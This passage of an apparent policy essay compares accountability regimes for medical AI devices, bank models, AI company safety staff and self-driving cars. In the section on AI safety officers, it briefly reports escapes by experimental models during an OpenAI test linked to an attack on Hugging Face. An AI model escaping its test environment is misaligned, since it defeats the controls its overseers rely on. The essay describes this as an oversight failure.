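| Lower a pass mark in the plan | Yes, in general |

The last row shows an important difference from the state laws on frontier models. A frontier developer can loosen its own safety framework and publish the new version up to 30 days later, while a device maker needs the FDA's agreement first. If a maker departs from its plan, the device it sells is generally illegal, and the FDA can seek to have it seized or ask a court to stop the sales.

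A plan can still give the maker a lot of freedom. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to Fibresolve, which reads chest CT scans to help diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. The maker, IMVARIA, added a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. In a test on 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease, the new version found 37 cases and the old one 34. False alarms fell from 29 to 26. These differences could be due to chance, but the plan did not require an improvement. IMVARIA had to show, as it had for the original, that the new version found more than 30% of cases and correctly cleared more than 80% of patients without the disease. It also needed good evidence that the new version was less than ten percentage points worse than the old one on both measures.

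The new version passed easily. An update that found slightly fewer cases could also have passed. That might be acceptable if the update brought some other benefit, but the margin is generous for a tool that finds fewer than half the cases. IMVARIA staff co-wrote the study, which tested both versions on the same patients from two American centres, using data collected between 2005 and 2018. The comparison between versions is therefore fair, but a hospital with newer scanners and different patients would still need to do its own check of the tool.

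### Few plans, and little public detail

Most AI devices have no such plan. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices (5.4%) that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a much higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%).

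Inconsistent FDA records may explain part of the gap. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* identified 34 radiology devices with plans by April 2026, 22 of them cleared in 2025. For nine of the 34, the FDA's database conflicted with the agency's own summary of the device. Plans are evidently becoming more common in radiology, but nobody outside the agency seems to have a reliable count.

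Hospitals also learn little from the public summaries. Only 74% of the plans that Dabek's team examined reported how the maker would notify users of a change. The radiology review found no summary that described continuous monitoring or gave a performance threshold for retraining the model. The full plans may contain this information, but hospitals cannot use it to compare tools.

### Why approve changes in advance

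Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software, supported a petition that would have removed much of this review. The petition would have exempted four types of radiology AI from FDA clearance under certain conditions and let makers judge what monitoring their own products needed. The FDA rejected the petition in April 2026 and suggested change plans instead, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

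The FDA had good evidence for refusing the exemption. For one type of software, it had put on hold every application that it went on to clear over several years. In each case the reasons included flaws in the performance tests or their results, and many of the companies had won clearance for similar products before. This is the FDA's own account and covers only one type of product, but it suggests that even experienced makers design poor tests when nobody checks them. RSNA, a society of radiologists, also opposed the exemption, partly because it would have let entirely new products into hospitals without review.

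Advance approval also reduces the conflict of interest that makes it risky to let developers judge their own releases. A company that has just spent $5m retraining a model will be tempted to explain away a disappointing result. It has less reason to argue for a low pass mark a year earlier, and the FDA can reject one that is too low. But the company still runs the tests and decides whether the model has passed, and the FDA does not check each result before release. The plan therefore works only if the company keeps honest records and the FDA sometimes inspects them.

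### The Epic sepsis model

A hospital must still choose the tool, check it on its own patients, decide how high a score should trigger an alert and watch for any decline in the tool's performance. A model from Epic, whose electronic records many American hospitals use, shows why this work matters. It scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it although the FDA had not reviewed it and few outsiders had tested it.

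Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They took 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019 and compared the model's scores with which patients developed sepsis. At an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, they found:

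| Result | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| Patient developed sepsis | 2,552 |
| Model would have raised an alert | 6,971 |
| Alert, and the patient had sepsis | 843 |
| Sepsis, but no alert | 1,709 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and about seven in eight alerts were false. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it would score the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and Epic had reported 76% to 83%. The study covered one hospital system, and Epic replied that hospitals should adjust the model before using it. But changing the alert threshold would not fix the model's poor ranking of patients. A lower threshold would have caught more cases and also caused more false alarms.

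Performance can also change even if the model stays the same. In a separate study of 24 hospitals, Wong's team found that the share of patients setting off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21% when Covid-19 arrived. Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020. A change control plan would not have prevented this increase, because it came from a change in the patients rather than the software.

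Epic overhauled its sepsis model in 2022 and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it, STAT reported that October. In 2024 Epic released free software for checking models locally. The advice is sensible, but it gives hospitals part of a developer's job, and a small rural hospital may have neither the staff nor enough sepsis cases to do it well.

Some hospitals have had better results. In a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients at MetroHealth in Cleveland, published in 2022, patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours when doctors and pharmacists saw the Epic model's warnings, compared with 3.0 hours when they did not. The University of California San Diego built its own model and reported in 2024 that sepsis deaths fell by 1.9 percentage points after two emergency departments began using it, although a before-and-after comparison cannot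 rule out other causes. An alert is useful only if someone has time to act on it, so MetroHealth's pharmacists probably helped as much as the score did.

### Who notices a decline

Many hospitals do not test the predictive models they use. Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) found in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* that 65% of hospitals in a national survey used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested for bias. A hospital that tested a model once could have answered yes, so regular monitoring is presumably rarer.

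Ordinary incident reports are a poor substitute because staff report sudden failures, but *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* points out that a model may get worse gradually. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that vendors should ensure their products keep working, but "that's not always happening".

Even a careful hospital may see too few cases to notice that a tool has become less accurate. Suppose the share of lung cancers the X-ray tool detects falls from 90% to 80% at a hospital with 50 lung-cancer patients a year. The expected number of missed cancers rises from five to ten a year. If the hospital investigates only when it counts ten or more in a year, it has about a 44% chance of overlooking the decline that year. The maker could detect the same decline much sooner by combining results from 100 hospitals, but the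 combined results would hide a problem at a single hospital, such as a badly adjusted scanner. Both therefore have to monitor the tool, and hospitals have to send their results to the maker.

For some software, the hospital is the only outside check. A 2016 law exempts certain decision-support tools from FDA regulation if they do not analyse medical images and a doctor can independently review the reasons for a recommendation. The FDA updated its guidance on these tools in January 2026, and Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* describes the recent changes as a relaxation of oversight. Administrative software, some wellness features and general chatbots also fall outside the agency's review. The X-ray tool is subject to review because it analyses images. Sepsis software has been harder to classify. The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a device, but Epic's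 model had already been in hospitals for years.

### When an approved change does harm

Suppose the software firm follows its plan, releases the update for the new scanner, and the tool starts to miss small tumours in older patients. Agyei (2026) separates legal liability, professional accountability, governance inside the hospital and oversight by the regulator in *Beyond the algorithm*, a paper on accountability gaps in clinical AI that includes the Epic model among its cases. Agyei calls the gap between them an "accountability vacuum", meaning that nobody has clearly assigned the duties or made them work in practice, even where laws exist. The distinction is useful here because the firm, the doctor, the hospital and the FDA can each owe an explanation for something different.

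The firm should be accountable first, and should normally pay for any harm. It chose to make the change, wrote the plan, holds the test results and can restore the old version at every hospital. The FDA's approval of the plan should not excuse the firm, because the agency approved a method for testing the update and never saw how it performed. If the firm tested the update on too few older patients, that was the firm's mistake, even if the FDA failed to notice.

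American law mostly allows this for radiology software. Nearly all of it reaches the market through clearance, in which the FDA compares a device with an existing one, and the Supreme Court held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that clearance generally leaves patients free to sue. The riskiest devices go through a stricter approval process. Under *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), that approval blocks most state-law claims that a device should have been safer than the FDA required, so patients with these devices could have the weakest claims. The maker of such a device might escape liability if it kept to its plan, but would be easier to sue if it departed from it.

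The hospital should answer if it ignored a notice about the update, used the tool on patients it was not meant for, or had no way of noticing a decline in its accuracy. Radiologists should answer for disregarding an obvious tumour, but they often cannot tell that a tool has become less accurate. When the FDA refused the exemption, it noted that after a screening mammogram, a doctor may be unable to tell a correct warning from a false one without a biopsy. Blaming the radiologist for a decline that shows only across thousands of scans would make her a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a failure she had little control over.

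The FDA should have to explain why it accepted a plan that did not test older patients separately. Patients can rarely sue the agency, because sovereign immunity typically protects regulators, according to *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*. The FDA answers to Congress, which cannot judge a plan it has not seen. Publishing the pass marks and the results of each update would help both Congress and hospitals, and reveal few of a maker's trade secrets.

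### Models with no fixed list of uses

The X-ray tool runs on a general-purpose model from another company, which may update the model without asking the software firm. The FDA addressed this problem in August 2026 in a nonbinding discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency would evaluate the finished device, so the device maker would have to find out when the underlying model changes. It could sign a contract that requires notice of updates, or rerun its tests every night, as the consultancy Innolitics proposed to the FDA in 2024 (*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026).

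The FDA also suggests that model developers could voluntarily give it confidential files about their models, which device makers could cite in their applications. A developer with thousands of other customers has little reason to do this. If a hospital tool depends on a model, the device maker should require the developer to give notice of changes, and should choose another model if it cannot get that.

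The paper's most far-reaching idea is to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the FDA has asked how to divide that monitoring between makers, clinicians and hospitals. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the FDA will accept this exchange, because it has been reluctant to do so for other devices. Caution about the idea seems right while hospitals monitor so little. In a study of 903 AI devices, Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) found that those with missing information about their clinical studies were more likely to face a recall. Although this is only an association, it is a reason not to treat premarket evidence as a formality.

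Change plans would be much harder to apply to a general-purpose model itself. The FDA wants a short list of specific changes, whereas a single update to such a model can alter how it performs thousands of tasks. Suppose a developer tested 1,000 tasks and each test had a 5% chance of failing by bad luck. About 50 would fail even if the model had not become worse at any task, so requiring an update to pass every test would block practically every update. Looser pass marks would reduce these false alarms but let some real declines through.

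A plan could instead list the harms that an update must not make more likely, which are far fewer than the possible uses. For example, a regulator could approve a test of whether the model still refuses to help make nerve gas and set the pass mark, and the developer could release an update only if the updated model passed. The developer would need permission to lower the mark, as a device maker does. This would be stricter than the state frontier laws and much quicker than a full review of every version.

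Approving model changes in advance would not deal with abilities that nobody expected. In one of the FDA's hypothetical cases, a hospital monitor detects when a patient becomes unstable. After retraining it, the maker finds that it can also predict instability. The maker needs a new application before it can advertise that ability, and until then it can leave the prediction out of the product. The developer of a general-purpose model has less control, because users can discover a new ability by typing a question. The developer would have to search for dangerous new abilities before each release and go back to the regulator if it found one.

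## Banks: named officers answer inside the firm

A medical device maker's change plan works only if someone in the company is willing to reject an update that the company has already paid for. Bank regulators have spent years deciding who should have that role in a bank. Since 2011, American regulators have asked banks to have independent staff check a model before anyone relies on it, although they loosened this guidance in April 2026. British regulators can fine a named manager when a bank breaks the rules in that manager's area.

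### One credit model and the people who check it

The American approach comes from *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Its guiding principle is "effective challenge", which means that informed people with no stake in a model look for its faults and get them fixed. They need the skill to find a fault, a reason to report it, and enough influence to make colleagues act.

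Suppose a bank's credit model estimates how likely an applicant is to default on a loan. The lending department wants to retrain it and add data on how money moves through applicants' bank accounts. The guidance does not prescribe any forms, but the roles it describes would usually lead to these sign-offs:

| Who signs | What they sign |
|---|---|
| Developer | A description of the change, its test results and its known limits |
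| Head of lending, who owns the model | A request to use the new version, accepting responsibility for how it performs |
| Validator | A report on the new version's faults |
| Head of model risk | Approval, refusal or limits on use |
| Internal auditor | A later check that the others did their jobs |

The validator takes 20,000 past loans and uses each version of the model to select the 15,000 with the lowest predicted risk. Of the loans the old version selected, 600 (4%) defaulted, compared with 525 (3.5%) of those the new version selected. But the new version underestimated defaults among 2,000 self-employed borrowers, predicting 80 when 140 defaulted. The head of model risk therefore approves it only for applicants who are employees, and the bank keeps using the old version for self-employed applicants until the developers fix the problem.

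The head of lending may dislike this decision, since self-employed customers can be profitable. Under the 2011 guidance, validators have explicit authority to challenge the model's users and take disputes to more senior managers. Risk staff can restrict a model's use, or let a department use it temporarily before validation is complete, for instance with a deadline for the validation.

This test is limited because the bank has repayment records only for people it lent to. If the new version approves people whom the old one always refused, the bank has no record of whether such borrowers repay. Under the guidance, banks should therefore keep comparing predictions with results and review every model at least once a year.

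Banks also keep an inventory of models in use, in development or recently retired. Each entry should give the model's purpose, the limits on its use, the date of its last update and the names of the people responsible. An inventory like this would help the retailer in the earlier example, whose logs might not record that the model behind its hiring tool had changed.

The board is ultimately responsible for the whole arrangement. The board or its delegates approve the policy each year, and senior managers report to the board on the most important risks.

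### A model from a vendor

If the bank buys its credit model, the head of lending is still responsible for it and the validator still has to check it. The vendor should explain how it built the model, supply test results and say where the model works badly. The validator might not be able to see the code, but can change one input at a time to see whether the score moves sensibly, or compare the scores with another model's. The bank then tracks how its own borrowers repay. It also needs a plan in case the vendor goes out of business or ends the contract.

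Under this rule, a bank is accountable for a bad model even if it bought the model in good faith. That is sensible for a large bank with its own statisticians, but a small bank would depend much more on what the vendor chose to tell it.

Validators can also give in to pressure. In January 2012, the JPMorgan Chase office behind the "London Whale" trades was exceeding its risk limit and wanted a new model for measuring that risk. The bank had independent validators, as the new guidance recommended, but under pressure from the office they approved a model that relied on spreadsheets staff updated by hand. The new model roughly halved the estimated risk, and one spreadsheet contained a formula error that made the risk look smaller. The office later lost about $6.2bn.

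The guidance also mainly protects the bank. A model that rejects creditworthy applicants from one neighbourhood may cost the bank very little, so a validator looking for financial losses could miss the error. Those applicants have to rely instead on laws, including a federal ban on discrimination in lending and a right to be told why a lender refused them.

### The looser guidance of 2026

On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the guidance. They also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge but makes much of the rest less definite:

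| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it is meant for | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30bn in assets |
| Validators' right to escalate a dispute | Explicit | Not mentioned, though they should have "standing and influence" |
| Risk staff's authority to restrict a model | Explicit | Not mentioned, though limits on use remain an option |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
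| Board of directors | Ultimately responsible | No section on the board |

Supervisors will no longer criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance, but they can still act if poor model management breaks a law or makes the bank unsafe.

This is defensible, because a bank can satisfy a checklist with an independent department that never finds anything. The agencies now say that the quality of validation depends on its rigour rather than on reporting lines. But a validator in a dispute with the head of lending could previously cite the regulator's own words about her authority. She now has to rely on internal policy, which the bank can change.

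The new guidance also excludes generative AI and agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers an ordinary credit score but not an agent that interviews applicants and recommends whom to refuse. Banks are supposed to decide for themselves how to control the excluded systems. KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to request information about AI models, including generative AI and agents, a step that may eventually lead to guidance on both.

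### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, the heads of failed British banks could often say that a committee had made the fatal decision or that nobody had told them about the problem. The Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016, makes that defence harder. Regulators approve the people who take a bank's most senior jobs, and each has a statement of responsibilities listing what they answer for.

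If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager, but it must first prove that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that job. The government dropped a plan to make managers prove that they had taken those steps. A manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail can also go to prison for up to seven years.

Fines under the regime have been rare. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers and markets, had 47 open investigations into senior managers on 27 April 2022, according to the law firm Macfarlanes. The best-known fine by then was from 2018, when Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, had to pay £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter that the bank was treating as whistleblowing.

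### The failed migration at TSB

The clearest technology case concerns Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers. The Spanish bank Sabadell took over TSB in 2015 and wanted to move it onto a new version of Sabadell's computer platform. Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run the platform with help from other suppliers. Abarca had run SABIS in Spain. At TSB he was responsible for the migration and for supervising SABIS.

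The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' safety, found that TSB had problems with each of the smaller groups of services it moved early (*Final Notice*, 2023). It also found that Abarca did not make sure TSB formally reassessed whether SABIS could handle the rest.

In a letter on 5 April 2018, SABIS said it was confident the platform was ready but noted that some tests were unfinished. It referred to assurances from other suppliers, which included caveats and in parts described what the suppliers expected to do rather than what they had done. Abarca told colleagues that TSB could rely on the letter, but he did not check whether SABIS had questioned the assurances. The board's papers did not include the letter.

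TSB moved its customers over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data arrived safely, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and all 550 branches were affected. Some problems lasted for months. The authority fined Abarca £116,600, which he reduced to £81,620 by settling. TSB itself had paid £48.65m to the two regulators, according to Mishcon de Reya's *First SMCR fine imposed for failed IT migration in 2018* (2023).

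The authority faulted Abarca for not asking which tests were unfinished, not reading the suppliers' caveats and not showing the letter to the board. He could have done all three, so the fine seems fair. But he did not control everything, because Sabadell had made the migration a main aim of the takeover and set a target of the end of 2017. Abarca had also been instrumental in postponing the move from November 2017, so he was not simply pushing it through.

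### What reasonable steps mean for AI

A bank that buys an AI model could easily receive a similar letter from the developer, saying it expects the next version to be at least as accurate as the last. After the TSB case, a manager who passed this on to the board as proof would be taking a personal risk. The manager should at least test the new version on the bank's own cases, find out what the developer has not tested, and keep a way to return to the old version.

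In September 2025 Britain's FCA said it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on its current ones, including those for senior managers. Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised this approach in January 2026 and asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance managers need about the AI their firms use. The committee was right to ask, because without guidance a manager cannot know what counts as a reasonable check on a system that even its developer only partly understands. A cautious manager may refuse useful tools, and a careless one may rely on the vendor's marketing.

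The Prudential Regulation Authority has combined the two approaches. Since May 2024, it has expected banks to make a senior manager responsible for managing model risk if they use their own approved models to calculate how much capital they need. Someone else validates the models, but that manager answers for whether the bank has good validators.

### Why make an officer answer

Compliance officers and validators see a decision before it harms anyone. A court may take years to hear a case, and the fine on Abarca came almost five years after the migration. The validator in the credit example found the problem with self-employed borrowers before the bank had made any new loans. She also had data that an outside inspector would have to request.

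Naming someone in advance also helps with the problem of many hands. If ten people sit on a committee that approves a model, each can assume that another has read the test results. A person whose name is on the statement of responsibilities has a strong reason to read the results herself. She can also tell an impatient chief executive that she will not sign something she would have to defend to a regulator.

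The fines seem too small to produce this effect alone. Suppose a manager will receive a £50,000 bonus for launching a system on time. The system has a 5% chance of failing badly, and a 20% chance that the regulator will fine the manager £81,620 if it does. The expected fine is only about £816. Losing a career in banking would cost the manager much more, so the threat of a ban or a damaged reputation probably accounts for most of the effect.

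### The risk of naming a scapegoat

An officer may have very little control over the decisions that create the risk, because the chief executive and the board choose the strategy, the budget and the launch date. If they give a compliance officer three weeks and two assistants to check a model that took a year to build, she may sign because her position requires it, and her signature will be weak evidence that the model is safe. She would then be a moral crumple zone, like the radiologist described earlier.

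She also depends on the firm for her job. An outside auditor who loses one client has others, but an employee who blocks a profitable launch may lose her whole income. Pay can weaken her judgement even without a threat. If she holds $20m of the company's shares, a justified delay that cuts their value by 5% would cost her $1m. To address this, the 2011 American guidance suggested that banks link validators' pay to the quality of their validations.

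A penalty is therefore fairer when the officer had the power to act. In 2017 Thomas Haider, the former chief compliance officer of the money-transfer company MoneyGram, agreed to pay $250,000 over failures in its controls against money laundering. US officials said he had the authority to cut off outlets linked to fraud and had not used it. If a compliance officer asks to close such outlets and is overruled, the person who made that decision should pay the penalty instead.

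The British regime covers chief executives, chairs and heads of business as well as compliance staff, so a bank cannot make its compliance officer the only person accountable. It also requires the board to approve the removal of the head of risk, so the chief executive cannot do it alone.

### Safety officers at AI companies

AI companies have created jobs that look similar. In October 2024 Anthropic named Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as its responsible scaling officer, the executive who oversees its safety framework. OpenAI has a safety chief, Saachi Jain. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that when current and former staff called for better whistleblower protection, OpenAI mentioned its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee, which board members lead.

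A bank validator would find Kaplan's two jobs an odd combination. As chief science officer, he helps build more capable models, and as scaling officer he has to ask whether they are too dangerous. He has the knowledge and influence that effective challenge requires, but he lacks the required separation from development. As a founder, he also has a large stake in the company's success.

OpenAI's safety arrangements have changed often. Gizmodo lists several departures, beginning with Jan Leike, who led the team working on the control of very advanced AI and left in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved his team, and disbanded an apparent successor in February 2026. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, the company also dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks,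 and gave the work to other groups. Spreading safety work around a company can bring it closer to the people building products, but it also makes it harder to say who should have stopped something.

In the Hugging Face attack, for example, nobody outside OpenAI seems to know who decided to continue the test after the escapes in May. The 2011 guidance covers models in development, so a bank following it would have listed the experimental models in its inventory and named the people responsible for them. Risk staff could have restricted the test after the first escape. In Britain, a regulator could then have asked the responsible manager what steps he or she had taken. Perhaps nobody would have stopped the test, but each of these people would have had a reason to consider it.

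### The dismissal of three researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). A week later the three published a letter they had sent to the company's leadership (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026).

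Their account appears in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job and nobody gave him more details. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep advanced models monitorable. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

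OpenAI disputes this. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that a thorough investigation had found clear breaches of its policies. It added that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It did not say publicly what information the researchers had shared or which policy each had broken.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company that shares security weaknesses with an outside evaluator needs rules about who sends what, and a researcher can break such a rule with good intentions. But a company could also use a vague confidentiality policy to remove people whose findings embarrass it. Outsiders cannot tell which happened here, because OpenAI holds most of the evidence and both investigated the case and decided it. The researchers said they feared that how OpenAI had talked about the dismissals would make colleagues less willing to disagree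 openly about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI was right about the breach, since other employees do not know exactly what to avoid.

A bank validator's position is stronger in several ways, though not in all of them:

| | Bank validator in the United States | The three researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Authority over a model | Could escalate a dispute under the 2011 guidance, and risk staff could restrict use | None that either side has described |
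| Outsider who sees the findings | A bank examiner with legal powers | METR, at OpenAI's invitation |
| Legal protection for reporting | Covers reports of lawbreaking to bank regulators | California covers reports to officials and suitable managers, but not to an outside tester |
| Protection from dismissal for breaking confidentiality rules | Little, outside protected reports | Little, outside protected reports |

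The examiner probably matters most. A validator who finds that her bank is ignoring a dangerous fault can tell the examiner without breaching confidentiality, because the examiner is entitled to see confidential records and can act on the warning. Korbak's contact, by contrast, was an evaluator that the company had invited and could choose not to invite again.

Lawmakers could give AI safety staff something similar without making them impossible to dismiss. They could require a developer to name the person who can stop a test or a release, and to tell a regulator its reasons before removing that person. They could also give other safety staff a right to show the regulator confidential material. If OpenAI had faced such a rule in October, an official could have read the messages to METR and judged whether the researchers had endangered anyone by sending them. The rule should name the chief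 executive as well, because a safety officer should not answer alone for the result if the chief executive can ignore the officer's objections.

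## Self-driving vehicles: one company answers for the machine

British banks have to tell their regulators in advance which manager answers for what. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* contains a similar rule, under which a company must agree to answer for how a car drives before anyone may sell it as able to drive itself on British roads. The main parts of the Act are not yet in force. Two American crashes show why a country might want such a rule.

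### Tempe and San Francisco

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car driven by software hit and killed her at 39 mph. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

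The report also strongly criticizes Uber. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a crash was imminent. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard when braking could only make a crash less severe, and relied on the driver instead.

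Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking. Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times with its system on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 simulations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Uber had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked what they were doing, although a camera filmed them. Arizona had no process for approving such tests, so no state official had reviewed these choices. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by a company that had not put safety first.

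Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the next year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family out of court.

The second crash happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but ran her over, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. She survived with serious injuries. The taxi had no safety driver to blame, and California could revoke Cruise's permits.

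California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had not shown officials the part of the video with the dragging. Cruise replied that it had played the whole video. A review commissioned by Cruise found that staff had tried to play it all, but that a poor connection may have stopped officials from seeing the dragging, which nobody from Cruise mentioned aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of a written report to the federal road safety regulator. It later paid $1.5m to that regulator, $112,500 to California's utilities commission, and a criminal fine of $500,000 for submitting a false report.

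These payments totalled about $2.1m, a tiny fraction of the more than $10bn General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits hurt the company far more. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December 2024. General Motors cited cost and competition, so the crash was probably not the only cause.

### Blaming the nearest person

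The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone", which seems to fit Vasquez. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, and Elish argued that a person with little control over a failed machine can similarly protect its maker by absorbing the blame. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although years of automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

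The Tempe crash fits this description only partly. Vasquez was at fault, because she had a brake pedal, a steering wheel and enough time to use them, and watching the road was her main job. But the NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that nearly always works. Uber should have expected some drivers to look away, even though it could not have known which ones.

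Uber could also have reduced the danger. If a lone operator looks away 10% of the time, two operators who each did so independently would both be looking away only 1% of the time, so removing one would leave the car unwatched ten times as often. Colleagues also distract each other, so the real difference would be smaller. Vasquez had the most control in the last few seconds, but Uber had much more control over how likely it was that such a situation would arise.

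The NTSB still named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's failings only as contributing factors. Visual Expert finds this surprising because the agency had accepted so much evidence against the company. The agency does not assign blame, and nobody can use its report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. But a reader who sees only the "probable cause" will think the driver alone was at fault.

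Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023), in *What's my role?*, offer a way to separate the parties more carefully. They first write down who has which task, then mark which tasks went wrong and what kind of responsibility follows. Responsibility can be causal, legal or moral, and in their later paper, *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, moral responsibility means having to justify what one did. This table simplifies their analysis of Tempe:

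| Who | Task | What went wrong | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Warn of a collision | Warned too late | Causal only |
| Vasquez | Watch the road and take over | Watched too little and acted too late | Moral and criminal |
| Uber | Assess the risks and monitor the driver | Did both poorly | Moral |
| Herzberg | Cross safely | Crossed at night, away from a crosswalk | Causal |

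The software helped cause the crash, but it cannot be held accountable because it cannot justify what it did. Uber is treated here as a single organisation because the accident report does not identify which of its staff made the decisions, an example of the problem of many hands. Vasquez was the only person at Uber whose name and task were both obvious from the start, which may help explain why she was the only one prosecutors charged.

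### A company that agrees in advance

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires a company to take responsibility for a car before the car is allowed to drive itself. The Act calls this company the authorised self-driving entity. It puts the car forward for approval and may be the manufacturer, the software developer or a partnership of the two, according to Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*.

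The transport secretary must first decide that the car can drive safely and legally with nobody watching the road. The company has to show that it is competent, of good repute and financially sound. The approval takes effect only when the government then enters the car and the company's name in a public register. If no company accepts the role, the car does not get approval.

From then on, the company is responsible for keeping the car up to the standard, including after software updates. If the car runs a red light, for example, that is a traffic infraction under the Act because it would be an offence if a person were driving. The regulator can fine the company, order it to fix the fault or make it compensate road users. It can also change, suspend or withdraw the approval after a single infraction, although the company can appeal. If the regulator only suspects a problem, it can suspend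 the approval while it investigates.

This is a good answer to the responsibility gap that Matthias described. The regulator judges the car by what it did and does not have to show that anyone at the company foresaw it. That is fair because the company could have refused the role, and accepted it knowing that the car might behave in ways it did not expect. The company can also buy insurance or raise its price to cover the risk, which a safety driver on an hourly wage cannot do.

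The same rule would be harder to apply to AI agents that break into computers. Many driving offences do not depend on what the driver was thinking, so they are easy to apply to a car. The main US hacking law requires intent, so a rule for agents would have to define a break-in without referring to intent.

The person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself. She must still be sober, awake and licensed. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains that she could watch the car's built-in screen, which would switch off when she had to take over, but could not use her phone.

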